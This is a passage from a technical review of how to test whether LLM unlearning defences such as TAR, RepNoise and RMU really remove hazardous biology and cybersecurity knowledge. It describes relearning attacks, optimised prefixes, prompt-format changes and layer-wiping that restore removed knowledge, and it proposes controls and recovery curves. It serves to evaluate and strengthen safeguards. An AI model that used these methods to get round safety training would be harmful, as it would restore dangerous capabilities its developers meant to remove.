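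The two explanations imply different results for an attacker who trains carefully. If TAR had made the knowledge hard to relearn, the plateau should have persisted under a more stable attack. It didn't, at least on the biology version that Qi and colleagues tested. The image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke had worked in much the same way, by disrupting the gradient that the attacker follows without removing the weakness.

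Designers can show whether a failed attack was trained properly by publishing its loss curve. If the loss explodes at the third step, the attack was a botched training run, however many steps the paper reports. It also helps if designers explain why they think their defence works, because that gives others something specific to attack.

In their own defence, Tamirisa and colleagues note that when TAR withstands an attack, the attack also leaves the model poor at everything else, and they argue that this is the attacker's problem. That is reasonable as long as the attacker can't avoid the damage. But honest users could also end up with a ruined model if their training data happens to include some forget-set material.

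### Knowledge that came back from unrelated text

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text without the removed subject, as Łucki and colleagues had. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely removed RepNoise's effect. Fine-tuning TAR on its retain set restored most of the biology accuracy, using up to about six times as much computation as the designers' attacks by their own estimate.

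In their interpretation, both defences had only hidden the knowledge or behaviour, which remained in the weights. They therefore advise caution with the word "unlearning", because it describes the designer's aim and not necessarily the result.

Tamirisa and colleagues report a result that appears to conflict with this. They fine-tuned TAR models on economics texts to check that honest users could still adapt them. The biology model's economics score rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. Both results can be right, because the economics test used updates a tenth of the size, on a different subject, and imitated an ordinary user rather than someone trying to recover the removed knowledge. It shows that one gentle kind of benign training leaves the safeguard in place, but whether the knowledge is gone should be judged by the test with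 the highest recovery.

### How the question reaches the model

The standard WMDP test gives the model a bare question. Chat models normally receive questions inside a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where a message starts and ends. Qi and colleagues retested the first version of TAR with the WMDP questions inside the template.

The model now tended to reply in free prose, so the most probable letter was a poor guide to its answer. GPT-4o and, separately, human readers identified the chosen option from the full reply, and replies with no clear answer counted as wrong. Accuracy was above 45 percent by either method, whereas the model had seemed to be guessing when given the bare question.

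They also looked at a smaller change, whether the prompt includes a marker for the beginning of the text. These are the biology scores when the tester still reads off the most probable letter:

| Prompt format | Original model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| With chat template | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| With start marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
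| With both | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

The start marker alone raised the first version's accuracy from 24.0 to 39.8 percent, recovering about a third of what the defence had removed. The original model's score also drops by about 21 points when the prompt has both features. A tester who used only that format would underestimate what the original model knows, and therefore how much there was to remove. Each prompt format therefore needs a score for both the original model and the unlearned one.

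The second version of TAR no longer has this weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues found that their retain set contained a lot of forget-set material, so training had preserved some of the knowledge they wanted to remove. They cleaned the data and used the same method to train new models, which scored near 25 percent in every format.

Qi and colleagues suggest trying a few reasonable prompt variations and don't expect anyone to test every possible prompt. Trying these variations takes little compute because it needs no training. A paper that reports results only for the bare question should at least say so.

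### What the defence cost

As Tamirisa and colleagues point out, a developer could overwrite a model's weights with noise, and no attack of modest size would recover the removed knowledge. The model would also be useless, so a robustness figure means little without a utility figure, which measures what the model can still do.

The researchers reported that accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects related to biology, fell from 67.3 to 54.9 percent, which they called a modest trade-off. Guessing scores 25 percent, so the model lost about three tenths of its margin over guessing. With RMU, accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

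Qi and colleagues then ran a wider set of tests. All figures are percentages, and a higher score is better except in the last two rows:

| Test | Original model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
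| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without the start marker and reported whichever result was better for the defence, so these numbers favour TAR. With the marker, the second version solved 0.1 percent of the maths problems.

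MMLU did not detect most of this damage because it only requires the model to pick a letter. A model can still rank four options fairly well when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph, but the maths test requires several lines of working. The TAR model often answered maths problems with strings of unrelated word fragments.

Qi and colleagues also tested the models on basic biology. They had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and checked the questions by hand. They then measured how garbled the replies were by their perplexity, which rises as text becomes less probable under another language model (here the older GPT-2). The original model's replies scored 3.8, the first version's 5.0, and the second version's 16.4. Many of the second version's replies were nonsense. Cleaning the retain set had fixed the weakness with prompt templates but made the model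 worse at basic biology, which WMDP scores alone would not show.

More surprisingly, the last two rows of the table show that both versions answered more harmful requests than the original model did, although TAR was meant to make the model safer. Qi and colleagues think the additional training may have undone some of the model's earlier training to refuse.

A useful report would therefore include, besides the robustness figure, results from at least one task in which the model must write out its answer, results on harmless questions close to the removed subject, and tests of the model's other safety behaviour. Using several benchmarks also makes it harder for a designer to tune the defence to a single reported benchmark.

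### How far two defences can take the argument

Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR because both teams had clearly stated their threat models and the conditions under which their defences would fail. That makes sense for a re-test, since a second team can't refute a vague claim, but the two defences are not a representative sample of the field. Teams that state their claims clearly may also be more careful in other ways, so other defences could do worse. Some less well-known defence might also hold up well.

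Two cases would be too few to estimate a failure rate even if they were a random sample. Two failures out of two are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with any failure rate from 22 percent upwards. Benchmarks that run the same attacks on many defences, including TAR, can give a better estimate.

The models were also small by current standards, with seven or eight billion weights. The main TAR results concern biology, but Qi and colleagues show that attacks on the same TAR model could also restore its chemistry and cybersecurity scores under some settings and seeds.

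The similar findings of these re-tests are less independent than they look, because Wei, Yangsibo Huang and Peter Henderson worked on both the study by Qi and colleagues and the one by Łucki and colleagues. People who work together tend to share software and ideas about which attacks to try. The strongest independent support comes from the designers of TAR, who had a strong incentive to find a mistake in the re-test but reproduced the variation between seeds and changed their claim.

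Case studies are useful for finding specific ways an evaluation can go wrong, and one clear example is enough to show that a problem is real. The seed problem in TAR would be worth checking for in any other defence even if it were rare, because the check takes only a few more runs. Failed re-tests don't prove that an approach is hopeless. Qi and colleagues expect that designers may be able to improve both methods, and accept that these defences may already require more effort from some attackers.

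## Control runs on the original model and on a model that never knew

Qi and colleagues could judge their attacks on RepNoise because, as a control, they had also attacked the same Llama 2 model without the defence and knew how harmful it became. A relearning result needs two controls, one on the original model and one on a reference model that was never trained on the removed knowledge.

For the first control, the tester runs the attack on the original model with the same settings. The original model has the knowledge and should still show it after the attack. If fine-tuning lowers the original's score on a biology test from 65 to 30 percent, the training has damaged the model, and a score of 30 percent for the unlearned model after the same training is no evidence for or against the defence. When the original model refuses to answer, the tester uses this control to check that the attack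 can elicit an answer, as Li and colleagues did with GCG.

For the second control, the tester runs the same attack on a reference model that was never trained on the removed knowledge. Any gain must come from the attack itself or from a weakness in the test, because this model had nothing to recover.

| Original model after the attack | Reference after the attack | If the unlearned model regains the subject | If it does not |
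|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the knowledge | Gains nothing | The knowledge was still in the weights | Evidence of robustness, for this attack and budget |
| Shows the knowledge | Gains a lot | Only a gain beyond the reference's counts as recovery | The model is harder to teach than an ignorant one, so look for damage |
| Does not show it | Gains nothing | The knowledge was still in the weights | No conclusion |
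| Does not show it | Gains a lot | No conclusion; check the set-up for errors | No conclusion |

As the third row shows, an attack that fails on the original model can still count against a defence if it exploits the defence itself. Against RMU, for example, an attacker might wipe the altered layer before fine-tuning. Wiping the same layer in the original model would probably harm it, but if the unlearned model starts answering again, the attack still counts against the defence. The first control is for interpreting failed attacks.

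In practice both controls give numbers and not a yes or no. One way to use them is to correct the recovery figure:

$$R_c = \frac{S_a(\text{unlearned}) - S_a(\text{reference})}{S_a(\text{original}) - S_a(\text{reference})}$$

where S_a is the score after attack a. With invented numbers, suppose that an attack takes an unlearned model from 29 to 51 percent, and that the original scored 65 before any attack. Simple recovery is 22 points out of 36, or 61 percent. If the same attack takes the reference from 28 to 36 and leaves the original at 66, corrected recovery is 15 points out of 30, or 50 percent. If it takes the reference to 51 as well, corrected recovery is zero.

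### Relearning from text too thin to teach the answers

Most relearning attacks train on forget-set text, which may contain answers to the test questions. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out that it did for some questions in the Harry Potter test by Lynch and colleagues. Hu, Fu and colleagues' own attacks used text that was related to the removed material but did not contain the answers.

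Their cleanest experiment used TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They taught all of TOFU to Phi-1.5, a small language model, and then unlearned 200 questions and answers about ten of the authors with gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict that text less well. The attacker's text mentioned one book by each author, and they tested whether the model could name the others. For a reference model that was never taught TOFU, they trained a plain Phi-1.5 on the attacker's text alone.

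| Training steps on the attacker's text | 30 | 48 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Phi-1.5, never taught TOFU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Taught TOFU, then unlearned | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The attacker's text did not teach the missing titles, so the unlearned model must have kept them. The sample is small, with two prompts for each of ten authors. Even if all twenty prompts were independent, a score of zero would rule out only true success rates above 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit is well below 40 percent but not far from 20.

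The second row also falls as training goes on. Hu and colleagues saw the same with every unlearned version they tried, with success dropping after about 40 steps. In one case the model named the right book after 30 steps, but after 48 it gave a made-up title resembling the one it had been training on. A tester who tested only at 60 steps would underestimate what the model still knew. Running the same training on the model that knew all of TOFU would show whether 60 steps harm recall even without unlearning, but the comparison doesn't include that run.

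In a second experiment, they made Llama 2 memorise eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel, unlearned the paragraphs, and fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters that GPT-4 had written. The model's continuations moved back towards the original wording, most clearly after two of the unlearning methods. A plain Llama 2 trained on the same facts got no closer to the real text, with an overlap score of 0.141 compared with 0.145 before.

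They also removed every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the attacker's text, then asked questions whose answer is Hermione Granger. The attack often worked, succeeding more than 70 percent of the time when unlearning had been light. But a plain Llama 2 was almost certainly trained on text about Hermione Granger, so it can't serve as a never-trained reference here, and their published controls don't cover this test.

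Hu and colleagues unlearned the hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge covered by WMDP from Zephyr-7B. They collected public articles related to 15 test questions, had GPT write general background paragraphs from them, and checked that no paragraph directly answered a test question. They then asked each model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.9. Three versions unlearned by training a small add-on averaged between 1.0 and 1.7, and fine-tuning them on the background paragraphs raised all three averages to between 5.1 and 5.2.

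There was no never-trained reference for this test. They did vary the attacker's text, though, which works as a placebo run. These are multiple-choice scores after unlearning by gradient ascent:

| Text used for fine-tuning | WMDP accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7 |
| Gibberish | 25.1 |
| Relevant background, in German | 43.8 |
| Relevant background, in English | 47.8 |

The gibberish run rules out the possibility that further training on any text would raise the score. But the background paragraphs were about the right subjects, so they may still have taught the model something useful.

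A smaller experiment suggests why related text is enough. Hu and colleagues made Llama 2 memorise long strings of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then unlearned the strings until the model never produced the pair. After 17 steps of training on the attacker's text, which always stopped at "Anthony", the model wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the memorised data, in 23 percent of tests if three times, and never if once. A plain Llama 2 trained on the attacker's text never produced the pair.

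Their explanation is that unlearning methods make each word of the forget set less probable given the words before it, but leave the links between words in place, so restoring one word brings back the next. A test on weakly connected facts can therefore find no recovery even when strongly connected facts would come back.

### Training on some facts to recover others

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a test that builds a similar safeguard into the data. The tester divides the facts to be removed into two groups, T and V, chosen so that knowing one group helps as little as possible in guessing the other. The developer unlearns both groups. The tester then fine-tunes the model on T and measures its accuracy on V. Xiao, Xu and colleagues describe this test in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) and use it to evaluate their own method.

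If the split is good, training on T can't teach the facts in V, so a higher score on V after training means the model still had them. One dataset consists of twentieth-century events and their dates, where learning the year of one event barely helps in guessing the year of another. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates from the WMDP questions, because training on a question in T would have taught the answer to its near-duplicate in V. Xiao and colleagues put 80 percent of the facts in T and 20 percent in V.

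Later papers often cite a figure of 88 percent from this work. Xiao and colleagues write that state-of-the-art methods showed recovery rates "exceeding 88%", but they do not say what the percentage is of. It could mean that the attacked model reached 88 percent of the original accuracy, or that it regained 88 percent of the accuracy it had lost. If the original model scores 64 and the unlearned one scores 30, the attacked model scores about 56 on the first reading and about 60 on the second. A score of 56 is a recovery of only 77 percent in the sense used so far.

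Xiao and colleagues' results from the same kind of attack on Llama 3.1 8B show how much a single number leaves out. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. The last two columns are calculated from Xiao and colleagues' accuracies.

| Test and method | Original | Unlearned | After attack | Share of original accuracy | Recovery |
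|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 95% | 90% |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking | 57.6 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 97% | 94% |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 78% | 62% |
| Biology, MLP Breaking | 64.0 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 92% | 85% |
| Dates, RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 94% | 88% |
| Dates, MLP Breaking | 68.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 | 75% | 59% |

The general finding holds, since each of these models regained more than half of what it had lost. But the 88 percent figure does not apply to unlearning in general, and anyone who quotes it should say which ratio, methods and facts it refers to.

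Splitting the facts doesn't fully replace a reference model that was never trained on them. Training on T also teaches the model what the questions look like and what sort of option tends to be correct, which helps on V even if the facts are unrelated. Running the same split on a reference model would measure this effect.

### Models that never read the material

For hazardous knowledge, a true reference model must be pretrained from scratch on data that excludes the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several such models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, to test whether filtering the training data protects open models better than later safeguards do. These models are also the best controls available for unlearning research.

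The filter used a list of technical terms compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. The stronger version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4 percent of the main training data. The weaker version sent some flagged documents to a classifier that could restore them. The baseline model had the same architecture and was trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens (pieces of words), without filtering. The filtered models did about as well as the baseline on general knowledge and much worse on WMDP biology.

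A program that always picks the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions in WMDP right. Relearning can teach a model to do the same, and a model that never had the knowledge could then gain about 20 points without learning any of it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions that scores each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

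Their attack fine-tuned each model on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They ran it four times per model, twice on all the weights and twice on a small add-on, and it took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. According to the abstract, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This suggests that a model that was never trained on a subject needs a great deal of text to learn it. An unlearned model that regains the subject within a few hundred steps had therefore kept some of its knowledge.

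They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with the same settings. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its own activations on hazardous text, quickly stopped working. The Wikipedia articles taught the filtered models no hazardous biology, so the circuit-broken model must have held the knowledge all along. This matches the first row of the table of four outcomes, here for hazardous knowledge, where Hu and colleagues had no reference. These experiments also indirectly support Hu and colleagues' result. If a model without the knowledge learns slowly from 305 million tokens of forget-set text, it is unlikely to learn much from a few paragraphs of public background, although the two teams used different models.

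The filtered models are imperfect references. Filtering by keyword leaves some relevant text in the data. It also removes harmless biology, so these models may learn the subject more slowly than a model that lacks only the dangerous part. They are also weak for their size, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the baseline reached 50 percent on WMDP biology and used the remaining computing budget for filtering experiments.

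### Controls for probes

Probes need controls too. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, train a probe to distinguish passages that a model has memorised, such as the opening of a common software licence, from paraphrases it has not memorised. They then test the probe on a passage it was not trained on. If the probe succeeds, it must have picked up some general sign of memorisation in the activations.

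The probe's accuracy on this task should be compared with its accuracy at distinguishing two paraphrases that the model has not memorised, rather than with the 50 percent expected by chance. Differences in wording alone let the probe distinguish such paraphrases with roughly 70 percent accuracy in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 80 percent in those of Mistral-7B. Rupa and Andy therefore report only the margin above this baseline, which averages 32 points across layers for Pythia-70M, a very small model.

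They also ran the probe on an untrained copy of Pythia-70M with random weights. It still showed an average margin of 19 points, more than half of the trained model's. The two models differ mainly in the deeper layers, where the untrained model's margin falls to slightly below zero and the trained model's stays at 24 points. A tester who reported the average without this control would have counted the architecture's contribution to the margin as memory.

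Another experiment comes close to having a never-trained reference. On a toy model with about 800,000 weights, Rupa and Andy trained a student to imitate a teacher that had never memorised nine secret strings. The student almost never produced the secrets and predicted ordinary text as well as the teacher did, but its activations differed from the teacher's. A probe scored 92 percent on the student and at most 66 percent on any layer of the teacher.

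These numbers are less conclusive evidence of retained memory for the unlearning methods they tested on Pythia-70M itself. Four published methods left the probe at 86 to 93 percent, but the test used only seven memorised passages. When they shuffled the labels at random, the best layer still reached 93 percent or more in about one run out of twenty. This comparison is harsh because the shuffled figure is the best of five layers, while the others come from a single layer. Still, the result would be more convincing with more passages, like the 30 they drew from Pythia's known training data in a separate test on the original model. None of this shows that an attacker could extract the text, and they suggest combining their probe with extraction tests.

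### The objection that tests teach the model

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise the best-supported objection to the whole method in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They argue that attacks put information into the model, which testers then mistake for leftover knowledge. If they are right, many of the results described so far exaggerate how badly unlearning works.

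Their main experiment starts from a model that had never seen TOFU. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which came out before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Accuracy rose significantly on the questions it had not trained on, which were about different authors. The benchmark must contain patterns that help a model guess answers about one author after training on others.

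Hu and colleagues had also trained a plain Phi-1.5 on TOFU material and got zero. The two results are compatible because the question formats differ. A model can learn to pick the most plausible of four options, but it can't guess the title of an invented book.

The objection extends to prompts. The optimised prefix that Łucki and colleagues used against RMU is 100 tokens long, from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can carry up to

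$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Feng and colleagues estimate that about 1,430 bits would be enough to store the answers needed for the attack's score of roughly 55 percent on WMDP biology. This shows that the prefix could hold the answers, but not that it does. Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on fewer than ten questions, whose answers supply fewer than twenty bits, so the rest would have to come from another source.

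To show that it can happen, they trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions. When they put the prefix in front of the questions for the ordinary version of the model, which had not memorised the answers, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent.

The prefix may have supplied answers, as Feng and colleagues believe, or it may have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew, since a score of 39.9 is well above guessing. Testing the prefix on a model that had never read any hazardous biology would settle the question. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues come close to this, and they withstood optimised prompts fairly well, particularly when they couldn't see the answer options together. That suggests that a prefix of this kind doesn't usually add much knowledge. Prompts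 can do so, though. When the team put a paper's abstract containing the answer before a question, the filtered models did as well as the baseline.

Either way, if an attack raises an ordinary model's score by 14 points, as in the Llama result, a tester should measure the unlearned model's recovery against the original model under the same attack, as the corrected formula does, not against the original's score before the attack.

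Feng and colleagues propose two principles. The first, minimal information injection, is that a test should put as little new information as possible into the model. The second, downstream task awareness, is that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, including questions it answers in its own words.

The never-trained reference largely satisfies the first principle. It measures injection without preventing it, and gives the result in points on the same test, which is more useful to a reader than an estimate in bits. This works even when the attack teaches no facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology documents deliberately filled with false statements, and the models' WMDP scores often went up, which a tester without a reference might have called recovery. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting hints in the questions.

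But subtracting the reference model's gain assumes that the attack would teach the unlearned model as much as it teaches the reference. An unlearned model that kept most of its general biology knowledge may learn hazardous biology faster than a model that lacks both, and a model damaged by unlearning may learn it more slowly. The correction is therefore rough, and most reliable when the reference gains very little.

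The reference doesn't help with the second principle, which concerns what testers measure. With the optimised prefix, the RMU model scored 53.9 percent when Feng and colleagues read off the most probable letter but only 26.3 percent when they checked the answers it wrote. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap with RMU. Fine-tuning raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9 to 48.1 percent, close to the original model's 51.8, but the average mark for written answers only rose from 1.9 to 2.2 out of 10. Most of the written answers repeated a single word or fragment. When they wiped the corrupted layer before fine-tuning, the average mark for written answers reached 4.8, but multiple-choice accuracy was only 40.3 percent. A paper that used only one format would have called one of these attacks, fine-tuning with or without the wipe, a failure.

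The objection does not always favour unlearning. Feng and colleagues also found that relearning usually took fewer examples when the attacker's data matched the format of the unlearning data, so a tester who uses a different format will underestimate how much knowledge remains. They tested few methods, using only academic benchmarks, and present their results as proof that the flaws exist, not as an estimate of how common the flaws are.

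### When there is no reference

Few teams can afford to pretrain a model without the subject. There are cheaper ways to get part of the same information:

- Use a model that came out before the facts existed. This works for invented facts like those in TOFU, but then the knowledge has to come from a short period of fine-tuning, and results on it may not carry over to what a model absorbed in pretraining.
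- Borrow the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. A team can unlearn hazardous biology from their unfiltered baseline and run the same attacks on its filtered twin.
- Train on text that can't contain the answers, or on one half of a split set of facts, and add a placebo run with irrelevant text.
- State how much information the attack could have put into the model. Feng and colleagues recommend a declared "injection budget", though they concede that their ways of measuring it are crude.

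A paper that has done none of these can report how high the attack raised the score, but shouldn't say that the model had kept the knowledge.

For some claims, it matters less whether an attacker has restored the knowledge or taught it afresh. A developer who releases a model's weights wants nobody to end up with a model that can help build a weapon, and a model that an attacker has taught is as dangerous as one that has recovered the knowledge. The model that never knew still matters as a control, because it shows the best result that removal alone could achieve. If that model can learn the material in 100 steps, no unlearning method that only removes knowledge will make relearning take longer, and the developer needs a different kind of protection.

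### Comparing methods from the same starting point

Controls also matter when a paper compares its method with others, because unlearned models often start an attack with different scores, and the starting score affects how robust they appear. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy after the attack and the gap between that and accuracy before it. The rows below are from their cybersecurity and biology tests. CIR and MCU are add-ons that steer unlearning away from activation patterns that many texts share, since those patterns are the easiest for an attacker to restore.

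| Test and method | Before attack | After attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7 | 43.3 | 11.6 |
| Cybersecurity, MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 17.0 |
| Biology, RMU with CIR and MCU | 32.2 | 39.5 | 7.3 |
| Biology, MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 7.6 |

On the cybersecurity questions, the RMU version is more robust judged by the gap, but the MLP Breaking version is more robust judged by the final score. On the biology questions, the gaps are almost the same, but the final scores differ by ten points. Since the models started about ten points apart, we can't tell from either measure which method is better.

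Two of the starting scores are below the 25 percent expected from guessing. That may be chance, or the model may have learned to avoid the right answer, which would mean it still contains some information about that answer. A rise from 20 to 25 percent gives an attacker nothing useful. Measured from 25 percent, the cybersecurity gap of MLP Breaking with CIR shrinks from 17.0 to 12.2, almost the same as the RMU version's 11.6.

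The same adjustment roughly halves MCU's advantage in one of the paper's main comparisons. To show that the choice of directions matters, Xiao and colleagues compared MCU with versions that leave out the same number of other directions. MCU's gap on cybersecurity was 5.7 points, compared with 17.4 and 17.7 for the others. But MCU started at 25.9 percent and the others at under 20. Counted from 25 percent, the gaps are 6.6 points for MCU and 11.9 and 12.6 for the others.

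The remedy is to unlearn every model to the same accuracy on the forget set before attacking it. Developers can usually do this by changing how long or how strongly they unlearn. Hu and colleagues found that the same method was much easier to reverse when they had stopped it early, so comparing a new method applied heavily with a rival applied lightly would mostly measure the difference in the amount of unlearning. The models should also keep similar general ability, because heavier unlearning tends to reduce it more. In the biology tests, the model scored 65.1 percent on MMLU originally, 45.5 after plain RMU, and 64.5 after the best new method.

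It is better to match the models at an accuracy somewhat above 25 percent, the level of guessing. Once a model scores at that level, further unlearning no longer lowers its score, so two models at 25 percent may have undergone very different amounts of unlearning. If a method can't reach the shared starting point, the paper can instead report accuracy before and after the attack at several strengths of the method.

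## Reporting recovery as a curve over attacker budget

Matching two models' starting scores makes their comparison fair, but only for the one attack the tester ran. A longer attack may reverse the result. A recovery curve addresses this by plotting recovery against attacker budget, from no attack up to the largest attack the tester can run.

### Two methods whose curves cross

A curve that compares several methods needs the same zero for all of them. If recovery is the share of lost accuracy that an attack restores, each unlearned model's own score serves as its zero, and a method that barely unlearned anything starts at zero along with the rest. Measuring from chance avoids this. With S(b) for accuracy after an attack with budget b,

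$$R(b) = \frac{S(b) - S_{\text{chance}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{chance}}}$$

The two measures nearly agree when unlearning has brought the score close to chance. For RMU after fine-tuning on five examples, they give 94 and 95 percent.

Chance is 25 percent on a four-option test only if the wording doesn't hint at the correct answer. If recovery on WMDP biology is measured from 25 percent, always picking the longest answer would count as about half of a full recovery for a model that originally scored 65 percent. On a test with written answers, chance is close to zero.

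The numbers below are invented. Chance is 25 percent, and the original model scored 65 percent. A tester has run the same fine-tuning attack on two unlearned models and on a reference model that was never trained on the removed knowledge.

| Training steps | 0 | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, accuracy | 27 | 35 | 57 | 63 |
| Method B, accuracy | 30 | 45 | 49 | 53 |
| Never-trained reference, accuracy | 25 | 27 | 35 | 47 |
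| Method A, recovery | 5% | 25% | 80% | 95% |
| Method B, recovery | 12.5% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Never-trained reference, recovery | 0% | 5% | 25% | 55% |

After 50 steps, method A has regained half as much of the removed knowledge as method B. After 500 steps, A has regained 80 percent and B only 60. Straight lines joining these points on a logarithmic step axis cross at about 180 steps. A tester who measured only at 50 steps would recommend A, and one who measured only at 500 would recommend B, even if both reported correct numbers.

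The reference had nothing to recover, so its gain shows how much of the rise in A and B could be new learning. Over the 5,000 steps, the reference gains 22 points, A gains 36, and B gains 23. New learning could therefore account for 61 percent of A's gain and almost all of B's.

B leads the reference by 5 points before the attack, 18 after 50 steps, 14 after 500 and 6 after 5,000. The 50-step result is therefore the best evidence that B kept some knowledge, because the reference has barely learned anything by then. By 5,000 steps, the reference has learned so much from the attack that the comparison is weak evidence of what B had kept, though it is still good evidence of what an attacker ends up with.

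### The unit and the axis

Training steps are the usual unit of attacker budget because training software counts them, but a step can involve any amount of text. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a framework for comparing open models under attack, fine-tunes for 500 steps, which at its settings is at most 8.2 million tokens. The longer attacks used 20 times as many steps but at least 37 times as much text.

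Counting tokens solves that problem, but it doesn't distinguish a thousand passes over one article from one pass over a thousand articles. The second is much harder for an attacker if the text is hard to find. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) give their attacker 40 question-answer pairs and 64 steps of four examples each, so the model sees each example about six times.

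Measuring the attacker's budget in computing time or money lets a prompt search and a fine-tuning run share an axis. But computing time depends on hardware, and money also depends on prices, so a dollar figure soon goes out of date. A sensible compromise is to plot recovery against steps or tokens, state the batch size and the number of distinct passages, and give the computing time beside the plot. If the threat model limits how much text the attacker has, the tester can draw a separate curve for each amount.

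The budget axis should be logarithmic, so that going from 5 steps to 50 takes as much room as going from 500 to 5,000. Unlearned models often recover early. On a linear axis that ends at 5,000 steps, the first 50 take up one percent of the width, so any recovery there looks like a vertical line. A logarithmic axis cannot show zero, so the score before the attack needs a separate mark at the left edge.

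The tester should extend the budget axis until recovery reaches the original model's level or stays flat over a roughly tenfold increase in budget. In the invented example, B gains 4 points between 50 and 500 steps and another 4 between 500 and 5,000, so it hasn't levelled off. A tester who runs out of money first should say so, because recovery might have kept rising with a larger budget.

### The strongest attack at each budget

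An attacker with only 50 steps would choose settings that suit 50 steps. So each point should come from the strongest attack that the tester found for that budget:

$$R^*(b) = \max_{c\,:\,\text{cost}(c)\,\le\, b} R(c)$$

where c stands for one choice of attack settings. This curve can't fall, since an attacker who has trained for too long can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Hu and colleagues saw success drop after about 40 steps, and on this curve their results would stay flat from that point.

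Testers can't always use checkpoints from one long run to measure recovery at smaller budgets. Many attacks lower the learning rate over the planned length of the run, so the model at step 50 of a 5,000-step run differs from the model after a complete 50-step attack. Separate runs of 5, 50, 500 and 5,000 steps take 5,555 steps in total, only 11 percent more than the longest run alone.

The learning rate matters most. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They took a small language model, added a part that sorts news articles by topic, and made fourteen versions whose outputs were identical and contained no information about the topics. The versions differed only in the scale of one fixed internal component. They attacked every version in the same way, with the same learning rate, and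 counted 70 percent accuracy as success.

At the largest scale, the attack typically succeeded after one update. At a fiftieth of that scale, it took 306 updates, and at smaller scales it failed within the limit of 500. In this set-up, reducing the scale has exactly the same effect as reducing the learning rate, so a tester could restore the fast recovery by raising the rate to match, except at a scale of zero, where this attack can't train the model at any rate. A tester who used one learning rate for every version would have overstated the resistance of most of the slow ones.

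The best score among many settings is partly luck. With 100 test questions and accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error is 5 points. If twenty settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would still score about nine points above their average. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the settings on one half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half. The reference and the original model need the same search.

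The plot should also show the attacked model's general ability at each budget, because a temporarily broken model looks robust, as the SAM+NPO model did after 50 steps in tests by Yan and colleagues. It should show the spread over random seeds too, because a defence such as TAR can resist recovery in some runs but not others.

### Retries are part of the budget

Reporting the best run is fair only if the budget includes the failed runs. If a 500-step attack succeeds in 30 percent of runs, five runs have an 83 percent chance of at least one success and use 2,500 steps. This gives two points for the plot, one for a single run and one for five. For at least a 95 percent chance of success, the attacker needs nine runs, or 4,500 steps.

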